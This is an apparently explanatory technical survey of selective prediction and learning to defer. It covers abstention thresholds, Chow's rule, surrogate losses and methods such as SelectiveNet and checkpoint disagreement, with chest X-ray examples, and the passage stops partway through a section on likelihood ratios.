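# Learning to defer and selective prediction: training models to abstain or hand decisions to people

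## What it means for a model to abstain or defer

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning in which models answer only some of the cases they receive. Such a model *abstains*, giving no answer, when its answer would probably be wrong. In learning to defer, a newer, related branch, the model passes some cases to a particular *expert*, human or machine, whose decision then stands. The model's training takes account of where that expert does well and badly. Both approaches improve accuracy by having the model answer fewer cases, so users need to know how many answers they must give up for each reduction in error.

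Chest X-rays are a convenient example because many of them show nothing wrong and radiologists are in short supply. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which software reports the normal images by itself and radiologists read the rest. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device in recognizing normal chest radiographs* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a small evaluation that compared a device's verdicts with those of radiologists on 522 images. The device flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal images and cleared 346 of the 458 normal ones, and some of its false alarms were caused by nipple shadows.

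If a hospital had accepted every "normal" verdict and sent the other images to a radiologist, the software would have decided 348 images, two of them wrongly, and the radiologist would have read 174. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers itself, here 348 out of 522, or 67%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those answers, here 2 out of 348, or about 0.6%. If the hospital had accepted all 522 verdicts, the error rate would have been 22%, nearly all of it false alarms. Deferring a third of the cases avoids 112 of the software's 114 errors. The radiologist still has to decide those cases and can also be wrong, but this evaluation couldn't measure that because it treated the radiologists' verdict as correct.

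Selective risk also depends on how common abnormal images are among the people being X-rayed. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates. Software classified 936,252 of 1,309,443 images as normal and was wrong about 749 of them, which gives a coverage of 71.5% and a selective risk of 0.08%, about a seventh of the figure above. The risk was lower because the applicants were healthier, with 1.5% of images abnormal instead of 12%. The software was no better at finding disease, since it missed 3.8% of the abnormal images, compared with 3.1% in the small evaluation.

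### Scores, thresholds and training

The part of a system that decides whether the model answers is the *rejector*. Write $g(x)=1$ when the model answers case $x$ and $g(x)=0$ when it abstains, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, then define coverage and selective risk as

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi},$$

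where $f$ is the classifier and $Y$ the true label.

Most rejectors use a *confidence score*, a number that ranks cases by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, and abstain when the score falls below a *threshold*. The most common score is the largest output of the softmax function. A neural-network classifier produces one raw number $z_i$ per label, and softmax converts these into positive numbers that sum to 1, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For example, raw numbers of 2 for "normal" and 0 for "abnormal" become 0.88 and 0.12, so the score is 0.88. People call these outputs probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right.

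Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score tracks correctness well enough, selective risk too. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk at every level of coverage. Lowering risk can mean losing much of the coverage. Nash and colleagues cite studies with thresholds at which the software caught more than 99% of abnormal images but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

Models learn their scores through training, usually by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. In the example above, it is 0.13 if the image was normal and 2.1 if it was abnormal. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. The number of errors would be a more natural target, but a tiny change in the parameters usually changes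 none of the predicted labels, so the error count gives no indication of how to adjust them. A *surrogate loss* is a smooth objective used in place of such a count. It is *consistent* if minimizing it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, gives the best possible decisions.

Training by reward suits language models better, because many different texts can be correct. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *three-outcome reward* gives different scores to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, for instance 1, 0 and $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the *error penalty*.

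### Ranking is not calibration

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Calibration is different from ranking cases well, and a score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model gets six of ten X-rays right and four wrong, and there are two possible ways to assign confidence scores to its answers.

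| Images | Model's answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 7 to 10 | wrong | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.60 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so with a threshold of 0.94 the model answers six images and makes no errors. But Score A is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 94.5% while the model's accuracy on all ten images is 60%. Score B is perfectly calibrated on these ten images but useless for choosing among them, because any threshold keeps all of them or none.

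Whether a user needs calibration as well as good ranking depends on how the threshold is chosen. A hospital that tests thresholds on labeled images will find the 0.94 threshold and needs only good ranking. A hospital that decides beforehand to accept any prediction at least 90% likely to be right also needs calibration, because with score A it would accept all ten images and get four wrong. Calibration also matters when a rejector compares the model's confidence with an expert's chance of being right, since it would choose a model with an inflated confidence of 0.93 over an expert with a 0.85 chance of being right.

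### Three problems under similar names

Authors use "reject", "abstain" and "defer" loosely, and the words cover problems that differ in what an unanswered case costs.

In the *reject-option problem*, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, each abstention carries a smaller fixed penalty $c$, and the aim is to minimize the total. For the 522 X-rays, letting the software clear those it calls normal gives a total of $2+174c$, while sending everything to a radiologist gives $522c$. The software is therefore worth using as long as the penalty for one missed abnormality is less than the penalty for 174 readings. Someone has to choose $c$, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this is difficult when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as missed tumors and minutes of a radiologist's time.

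In *selective classification*, the user sets a limit on risk or coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. The user may set a maximum selective risk, such as El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of an error rate below 2%, and ask for as much coverage as possible. Or the user may fix the coverage, perhaps because the radiologists can read only 174 images a day, and ask for the fewest errors on the images the model handles. Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty, a maximum risk and a minimum coverage all lead to the same form of strategy: use the best available classifier and abstain when its chance of error on a case exceeds a cut-off, choosing at random, where necessary, for cases exactly at the cut-off. (The next section derives the cut-off.) A score that ranks cases by their true chance of error is enough to build this strategy. The reject-option problem and selective classification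 therefore differ mainly in what the user has to specify.

*Learning to defer* changes the order in which cases are passed on. The penalty for passing on a case is now the chance that a particular expert gets it wrong, plus any charge for the expert's time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

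Using a fixed penalty for deferring can lead to quite different choices than using the expert's actual accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right on each of two images and 90% likely on a third, while a radiologist's chances on the same images are 95%, 60% and 99%. A fixed penalty treats the first two images alike and defers the third last, if at all. Someone who knew the radiologist's record and ignored reading time would defer the first and third images and leave the second to the model, even though it is one of the two on which the model is least reliable. Madras and colleagues proved that the fixed penalty is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input.

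A trained rejector may not be able to find these differences. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings for 14 findings. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, and each was better on some findings, so deferral should have helped. But a rejector that chose between the two reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting on a modest dataset. They had also pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one composite expert, which hides individual strengths that a rejector might have used. When they added the option of a radiologist who sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

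### Why a model should give no answer

Two patients can have X-rays that look the same although only one of them is ill. A model that receives only the image cannot tell them apart, however many images it is trained on. This is called irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, but it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that such noise can be understood as the result of missing features. Nash and colleagues mention a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The smoking history is in the referral but not in the image, so a radiologist who has read the referral can be reliable where any image-only model has to guess. This is one of the better reasons to defer instead of merely abstaining.

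Ignorance is different because more data would reduce it. A model trained on chest images of adults may do badly on images of children until its training set includes them. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term novelty rejection for abstaining on inputs unlike the training data, and ambiguity rejection for abstaining where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. Ambiguity in their sense can come from noise or from a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More data would not correct the straight line's errors, but a more flexible model would. Softmax scores are an unreliable guide to novelty because they must sum to 1 over the labels the network has, so a photograph of a foot will still be scored as some mixture of "normal" and "abnormal" lungs.

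A language model makes a *policy refusal* when it declines to answer because its developer forbids the answer, as when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. The answer might well have been correct. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for an obscure chemist's date of birth is abstaining. An abstention is judged by whether the answer would have been wrong, which is irrelevant to a policy refusal. Both may begin with the same apology, so a researcher who counts every "I can't help with that" as an abstention will credit a model with caution about its errors that it may not have. Radiology has a rough counterpart to policy refusal. According to Nash and colleagues, current UK rules require a human operator to sign every report, so every image goes to a person whatever the software's score.

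### From character readers to language models

Selective prediction began with machines for reading print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) described a system for recognizing characters blurred by bad printing and electrical noise, with one channel for each character and another for rejection. The system minimized either the expected loss from its decisions, with a fixed penalty for rejection, or the error rate at a given rejection rate, which fixes the coverage. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the general relation between the error and rejection rates and showed that the error rate follows directly from the rejection function.

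Chow assumed the underlying probabilities were known. Over the following decades, researchers added reject mechanisms to many learning methods, but El-Yaniv and Wiener found no general account of what a learner could achieve from a finite sample. Their 2010 paper supplied one for problems without noise, where some candidate classifier is exactly right. In this setting, a learner can avoid all errors by keeping every candidate that fits the training examples and answering only where they all agree. With a finite list of candidates, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, it may not shrink. Even for straight-line classifiers, they constructed a case in which a learner that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on everything.

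All this work ignored the experts who decide the rejected cases, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) observe in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. Madras and colleagues included the expert in the training objective and named the approach learning to defer, but they had to simulate the decision-makers because real decision records were hard to get. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then found a consistent surrogate loss for classifiers with any number of labels, which needs only one extra output on an ordinary network. Their chest X-ray experiments also used synthetic experts.

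Language models don't fit Chow's scheme neatly. A classifier picks from a fixed list or rejects the input, while a language model writes text, which can include "I don't know". Many wordings can express the same correct answer, so the probability of a particular string is not the probability of being right. This is one reason to train models to report a *stated confidence*, a probability that the answer they give is correct. The expert can also be a larger model instead of a person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a small model handles easy inputs and passes difficult ones to a larger model. Because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, the paper leaves both models unchanged and trains only the rejector.

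## Pricing errors and setting the threshold

A model should answer a case when the expected cost of answering is no higher than the cost of abstaining. In the reject-option problem, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. Let $p$ be the probability that the most likely label is correct. Any other label would be wrong at least as often, so the model has only two options to compare:

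$$\text{answering costs } p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot 1=1-p,\qquad \text{abstaining costs } c.$$

Answering is the better choice when $1-p\le c$, or equivalently $p\ge 1-c$. This is Chow's rule, and it minimizes the total loss over all cases because each decision affects only its own case.

With $c=0.2$, one error counts as much as five abstentions, and the threshold is 0.8. If the model is 90% likely to be right about an X-ray, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from abstaining. At 70%, the expected loss from answering is 0.3, so the model should abstain. If $c$ is high enough, the model should always answer. With two labels, this happens when $c\ge 0.5$, because the more likely label is right at least half the time.

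### Scores instead of costs

Tests of language models usually award points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses the error penalty $\lambda$. The expected score from answering is

$$p-\lambda(1-p)=(1+\lambda)p-\lambda,$$

which is positive when $p>t$, where $t=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is the same as Chow's, with $c=1-t$.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Equivalent abstention cost c |
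|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

(*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 0.67.)

A test can also give credit for abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, then answering has an expected score of $p$ and is worthwhile when $p>t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the earlier scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)=-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Since the same conversion applies to every score, it can't change which strategy does best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer giving credit for abstentions because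 it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the test-taker should guess when they are more than 75% likely to be right.

With $\lambda=0$, the expected score from answering is $p$, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Ordinary accuracy works this way. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

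The analysis above gives the best decision for a model that already knows $p$. But training a model on the same scores can push it toward abstaining on everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

### Choosing the cost in practice

The most direct method is to compare the harm from an error with the cost of a review. If a review takes $10 of staff time and an error costs $200 to put right, then $c=10/200=0.05$ and the threshold is 0.95. Where harm is hard to express in money, a manager can ask how many reviews would be worth doing to prevent one error. If the answer is 20, $c$ is again 0.05. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 2% of the time, abstaining really costs 0.07 and the threshold falls to 0.93. (When the reviewer's chance of error varies from case to case, the problem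 becomes learning to defer.)

The developer of a general-purpose language model can't do this calculation once for all users. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up load limit for an elevator. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it abstains.

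In selective classification, where the user limits risk or coverage instead of naming a cost, finding the threshold requires knowing how the probabilities are distributed. Take 1,000 cases in five equal groups:

| Probability of being right | Expected errors in this group | Cases answered, down to this group | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 0.97 | 6 | 400 | 2% |
| 0.92 | 16 | 600 | 4% |
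| 0.80 | 40 | 800 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 80 | 1,000 | 14.4% |

With $c=0.05$, the model answers the top two groups and people review the other 600 cases.

Suppose the user asks instead for a selective risk of at most 5%. The model can answer the top three groups, with an expected 24 errors, and also 40 of the cases at 0.80, chosen at random. That makes 32 expected errors in 640 answers, or 5%. The threshold is therefore 0.80, and some answers have a 20% chance of being wrong. The limit allows this because it applies to the average, so low-risk answers offset riskier ones. Franc and colleagues derived the general formula, in which the highest risk accepted on a single case is never below the limit on the average. A user who wants every answer to be at least 95% likely to be right needs a threshold of 0.95.

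Now suppose people can review only 300 cases. The model has to answer the other 700, so it takes the top three groups and half of the cases at 0.80. The threshold is again 0.80, and the model is expected to make 44 errors, or 6.3% of the cases it answers.

A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to $c=0.2$, so both users are acting as if one error were as bad as five reviews. Working out this ratio is a useful check on a threshold. A hospital willing to do 100 readings to prevent one missed tumor should set its threshold higher than 0.80, even if "at most 5% errors" sounds reasonable.

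The three methods also respond differently when the mix of cases changes. If the 200 easiest cases disappear, the user with a fixed cost keeps the threshold at 0.95, and the selective risk rises from 2% to 3%. The user with the 5% limit has to raise the threshold to 0.92 and send more cases to people. The user with 300 reviews keeps the threshold at 0.80, and the error rate rises from 6.3% to 8.4%.

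### When some errors cost more than others

Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed disease, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a radiologist's reading. If the patient has the disease with probability $q$, the expected loss is $100q$ for reporting "normal" and $5(1-q)$ for reporting "abnormal".

| Chance of disease | Cost of "normal" | Cost of "abnormal" | Cost of a reading | Best choice |
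|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | report "normal" |
| 3% | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1 | abstain |
| 85% | 85.00 | 0.75 | 1 | report "abnormal" |

The model should report "normal" when $100q\le 1$, meaning the chance of disease is at most 1%, and "abnormal" when $5(1-q)\le 1$, meaning it is at least 80%. Between 1% and 80%, the model should abstain.

No single threshold on the probability of being right can reproduce these decisions. The model should abstain on the second patient, even though "normal" is 97% likely to be correct, and answer on the third, even though "abnormal" is only 85% likely to be correct. The rule has to compare expected costs, and Franc and colleagues proved their results in that more general form. At $q=4.8\%$, both reports have an expected cost of 4.76, so if a reading cost more than that, the model should never abstain.

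Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, study a version of this problem in which the cost of abstaining may also depend on the true label. They prove that the probabilities at which the model should abstain always form a single interval. Suppose waiting for the radiologist does 10 extra units of harm to an ill patient, so abstaining costs $1+10q$. The lower cut-off barely moves, from 1% to 1.1%, but the upper one drops from 80% to 27%, because risking a false alarm is now often better than waiting.

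Casacuberta and Kanade also show that a developer need not retrain the model whenever the penalties change. If the model's probabilities are calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of cases, a property called multicalibration, the user can recompute the cut-offs instead. The resulting decisions are guaranteed to be nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison class, though that rule might not be very accurate.

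### If the probabilities or the cost are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is correct and $c$ is known, but small errors in either do little damage. If the true cost of abstaining is 0.2 and a user sets it at 0.1, the model abstains needlessly when $p$ is between 0.8 and 0.9, which adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost of each such case. If the model picks the most likely label but its probability is off by at most 0.05, a wrong decision about whether to abstain adds at most 0.05. Large errors in the probabilities are more serious. If a model reports 0.99 but is right only half the time, it answers at an expected cost of 0.5, when abstaining would have cost 0.2.

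A model's confidence may also be more accurate for some labels than for others. Suppose a model that reports 0.85 is right 95% of the time when it answers "normal" and 70% of the time when it answers "abnormal". A threshold of 0.8 accepts both answers, although the "abnormal" ones are right less than 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each label and reports a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single threshold gives. This is consistent with Chow's rule, under which a single threshold is enough if the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally serious.

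### Ignorance from scarce data

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, raise a more basic objection. Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so it accounts for noise but not for ignorance. They propose an *epistemic reject option*, which abstains only because of ignorance.

Their method uses Bayesian learning, which keeps many candidate settings $\theta$ of the model's parameters and weights them by how plausible they are given the training data $D$. The prediction $p(y\mid x,D)$ is the weighted average over the candidates. The rule then estimates the *regret*, meaning how much worse the prediction is than the one a predictor would make if it knew the true $\theta$. When every error costs 1, the expected regret is

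$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\Big]-\max_y p(y\mid x,D),$$

and the model abstains when $E(x)$ exceeds a chosen cost $\delta$.

Suppose the model gives each of two X-rays a 60% chance of being abnormal. Its training data includes thousands of images like the first, about 60% of them abnormal, so all the candidates give 0.6 and the regret is $0.6-0.6=0$. The training data includes few images like the second. Half of the candidates, by weight, give a 95% chance of an abnormality and half give 25%. Predictions based on whichever half was right would be correct 95% or 75% of the time, 85% on average, so the regret is $0.85-0.6=0.25$. With $\delta=0.2$, the epistemic rule answers on the first image and abstains on the second.

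Chow's rule misses the difference between ignorance and noise if the user fits a single model and treats its outputs as the truth. But the user can also apply the rule to the averaged probability, a Bayesian version that Franc and Paplham discuss. With $c=0.2$, this version abstains on both images because each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. It accounts for ignorance but doesn't separate it from noise. The expected regret can never exceed the total chance of error, so at equal costs the epistemic rule never abstains on a case that the Bayesian version would answer. It can only differ by answering more of the noisy cases.

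That would be a poor change for someone who wants few errors, but it can make sense when abstaining means asking someone else. Imagine an expert who sees the same image, makes the best possible prediction from it and charges $\delta$. On the first X-ray, this expert would also be wrong 40% of the time, so paying the fee would not reduce errors. On the second, the expert would be wrong only 15% of the time on average. The epistemic rule gives exactly the right decisions about when to ask this ideal expert. Real experts may do worse, or better if they have information that the image lacks.

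Franc and Paplham tested the idea only on simulated data, fitting cubic curves to noisy points in 3,000 trials at each of several training-set sizes. Ranking cases by expected regret is meant to minimize actual regret, and it gave the lowest actual regret at every size. With few training points, ranking by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty came from the lack of data.

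In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) then turned to real images that many people had labeled, using the spread of labels as a stand-in for the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, expected loss and regret ranked the images in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean identical orders). Across five other image datasets, the median correlation was 0.95 for networks trained as usual on one label per image. At a given coverage, the two rules would therefore abstain on largely the same images.

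The orders differed more when the networks learned from the full spread of human labels, which left less ignorance and relatively more noise. The correlation was then about 0.5 on two of the datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, so the choice of rule would matter there. But current methods could hardly exploit the difference. Combining a method's estimates of noise and ignorance brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best achievable trade-offs than using the better estimate alone.

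Paplhám and colleagues tested whether high regret could guide the choice of which images people should label next. They computed regret from the human labels, which no real system would have. Even so, choosing by simpler scores, such as how evenly the prediction was spread over the labels, generally yielded more useful images. On most of the datasets other than CIFAR-10H and a collection of faces, choosing by regret was about as good as choosing at random, or worse.

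## Building a classifier that can reject inputs

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, but a trained classifier gives only an estimate of it. The simplest abstaining classifier uses that estimate directly. A developer trains a network with cross-entropy, runs it on held-out labeled cases, and sorts those cases by their top softmax probability. The developer then sets the threshold that gives the coverage or selective risk the user wants. This method has been the baseline for neural networks since 2017.

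*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) reports how its method performs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.07% | 61 |
| 90% | 2.78% | 25 |
| 80% | 1.05% | 8 |
| 70% | 0.47% | 3 |

The first 100 abstentions remove 36 errors, the next 100 remove about 17, and the third 100 remove about 5. A perfect ranking would have removed all 61 errors with 61 abstentions. Researchers have tried to approach this ranking by changing how the classifier is trained and by computing a better score after training.

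### A separate rejector

In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pointed out that thresholding confidence can fail badly when the classifier is too simple for its data. To put numbers on their example, suppose cases are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10. Below 3, half are positive and half negative. Between 3 and 6 all are negative, and above 6 all are positive. A classifier limited to one cut-off does best with it at 6, where it gets 15% of the cases wrong, all of them below 3.

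If distance from the cut-off serves as the confidence score, this classifier assigns high confidence to the cases it gets wrong. Abstaining on everything within 3 of the cut-off raises the error rate on the remaining cases from 15% to 37.5%. A separate rejector that abstains on inputs below 3 would remove every error and keep 70% of the answers.

Cortes and colleagues therefore train two functions together. The sign of the predictor $h(x)$ gives the label, $y=+1$ or $-1$, and the model abstains when the rejector $r(x)$ is zero or negative. (Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) call this the predictor–rejector formulation.) To minimize the reject-option loss, with its cost $c$ for an abstention, they use this surrogate:

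$$\max\Big\{1+\tfrac12\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\Big(1-\tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;\; 0\Big\}.$$

The first term grows when the rejector accepts a case that the predictor gets wrong, and the second grows when the rejector abstains. If $c=0.25$ and $h$ and $r$ can take any values, the best way of answering a case gives a surrogate loss of 0 when the answer is right and 2.5 when it is wrong. The best way of abstaining gives 0.625 either way. Answering is therefore better when the chance of error is below $0.625/2.5=0.25$, which is Chow's rule again, and the surrogate is consistent.

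Cortes and colleagues compared this method with an algorithm that thresholds the predictor's own confidence, using seven small datasets and $c=0.25$. The separate rejector had a lower total loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the "skin" dataset, it abstained on 5.2% of cases rather than 9.3%, and its error rate on the cases it answered was 3.0% rather than 13.5%. On "liver", the one dataset where it had the higher loss, it abstained on 98% of cases and had a loss of 0.248, compared with 0.25 for abstaining on every case.

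The argument is weaker for neural networks. A flexible network can learn that labels are mixed below 3 and output a probability near 0.5 there, so its confidence would identify the right cases to reject.

### SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers

Two methods from 2019 build the decision to abstain into a neural network. *SelectiveNet*, by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, describes a network whose shared layers feed three outputs, or heads. One head predicts the label. A selection head outputs a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the model answers when $g(x)$ exceeds 0.5. An auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training.

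The user chooses a target coverage $\kappa$ in advance. With $\ell_i$ for the prediction head's loss on training case $i$, $\ell'_i$ for the auxiliary head's loss and $\bar g$ for the average of $g$ over the $n$ cases, training minimizes

$$\alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\mu\,\max(0,\kappa-\bar g)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1n\sum_i \ell'_i .$$

The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk, since cases with a low $g$ contribute little to it. Minimizing it alone could lead the network to accept a few easy cases and ignore the rest, so the second term penalizes any shortfall from the target coverage, with a weight $\mu$. If the target is 80% and the average of $g$ is 0.7, the penalty is $0.01\mu$; at 0.8 or above it is zero. The last term, which $\alpha$ balances against the others, trains the auxiliary head to label every case. According to *Selective Prior Synchronization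 via SYNC Loss* (2026), this keeps the shared layers from overfitting to the confident cases. Because the target is set before training, a user who later wants a different coverage has to train again or use a threshold that the training didn't aim for.

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds an abstain output to the list of labels and uses a loss based on betting. In this analogy, the network starts with one unit of money, bets $p_j$ on each label $j$ and keeps $p_0$ in reserve. A bet on the true label $y$ returns $o$ times the stake and the other bets are lost, so the network finishes with $o\,p_y+p_0$. Training minimizes $-\log(o\,p_y+p_0)$, and the network abstains on inputs where $p_0$ is large.

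With two labels and a payout of $o=1.5$, the best reserve is three times the chance that the likelier label is wrong, capped at 1. The network should hold back 0.3 when it is 90% likely to be right, 0.6 when it is 80% likely, and everything when it is less than two thirds likely. A perfectly trained abstain output would therefore rank cases in the same order as perfect softmax probabilities, except that all cases below two thirds would tie. Any advantage over softmax has to come from what real networks learn when training is imperfect.

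Rabanser and colleagues found an advantage in practice when they compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They also included self-adaptive training, a 2020 method that has an abstain output and uses the network's earlier predictions to soften doubtful training labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10: risk at 90% coverage | CIFAR-10: coverage at 0.5% risk | SVHN: risk at 90% coverage | SVHN: coverage at 0.5% risk |
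|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 2.78% | 71.2% | 0.82% | 70.0% |
| SelectiveNet | 2.29% | 74.7% | 0.71% | 86.0% |
| Deep Gamblers | 2.19% | 75.2% | 0.63% | 86.4% |
| Self-adaptive training | 1.90% | 76.0% | 0.58% | 87.9% |

At full coverage the four networks were about equally accurate, with error rates between 6.06% and 6.13% on CIFAR-10. The trained methods must therefore have ranked the cases better. But each of them changes both the training and the score, so we can't tell from the table which change helped.

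Researchers tested purpose-built selection mechanisms by keeping the trained network and changing only the score used to decide when to abstain. Ranking inputs by the classifier's own outputs beat those mechanisms by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. Much of the gain had come from training, and little from the selection head, the part of the network meant to decide when to abstain. One likely reason is that large networks label nearly all their training cases correctly, so the selection head has few mistakes to learn from.

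The same work improved results further by adding an entropy penalty to the training loss. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the labels. It is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 one, so the penalty pushes the network to put more probability on a single label. Someone who uses one of the 2019 methods today should probably keep its training procedure and discard its selection score.

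### Disagreement between checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it trains. Rabanser and colleagues realized that a confidence score can be computed from these copies without changing how the network is trained. The final network and every checkpoint label the new case. The final label is probably right if the checkpoints settled on it early in training, and more doubtful if they were still switching labels late in training.

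Let $t$ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and let $a_t$ be 1 if the checkpoint at $t$ disagrees with the final label and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_t v_t\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t},\qquad v_t=1-t^{0.05},$$

and the model abstains when $s$ is low. It always answers if no checkpoint disagrees. Because $v_t$ shrinks as training goes on, late disagreements pull the average down. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, an image on which only the first two disagree scores 0.093. If the checkpoints at 0.8 and 0.9 disagree as well, the score drops to 0.051.

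This checkpoint-based method matched the best of the trained methods. At 90% coverage, its selective risk was 1.83% on CIFAR-10 and 0.55% on SVHN. At a risk of 0.5%, its coverage on SVHN was 88.1%. Using 25 to 50 checkpoints gave most of the benefit, although hundreds helped at very low error rates. The published version, *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to numerical predictions and time series by measuring how unstable the predictions are across checkpoints, and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods.

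Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, presents the method as a way to avoid the computation required by an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs the developer averages. The method does avoid the extra training, but answering one case with 25 checkpoints takes 25 passes through the network, while an ensemble of five takes five. It also can't detect an error if training settles early on the wrong label, because every later checkpoint will predict the same wrong label.

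### Likelihood ratios

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2026) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. Let $p_c(x)$ describe how common inputs like $x$ are among the cases a classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how common they are among those it gets wrong. By the lemma, accepting an input only when the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is above a threshold lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

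This doesn't replace Chow's rule. If $a$ is the classifier's overall accuracy and $p$ is its chance of being right on $x$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

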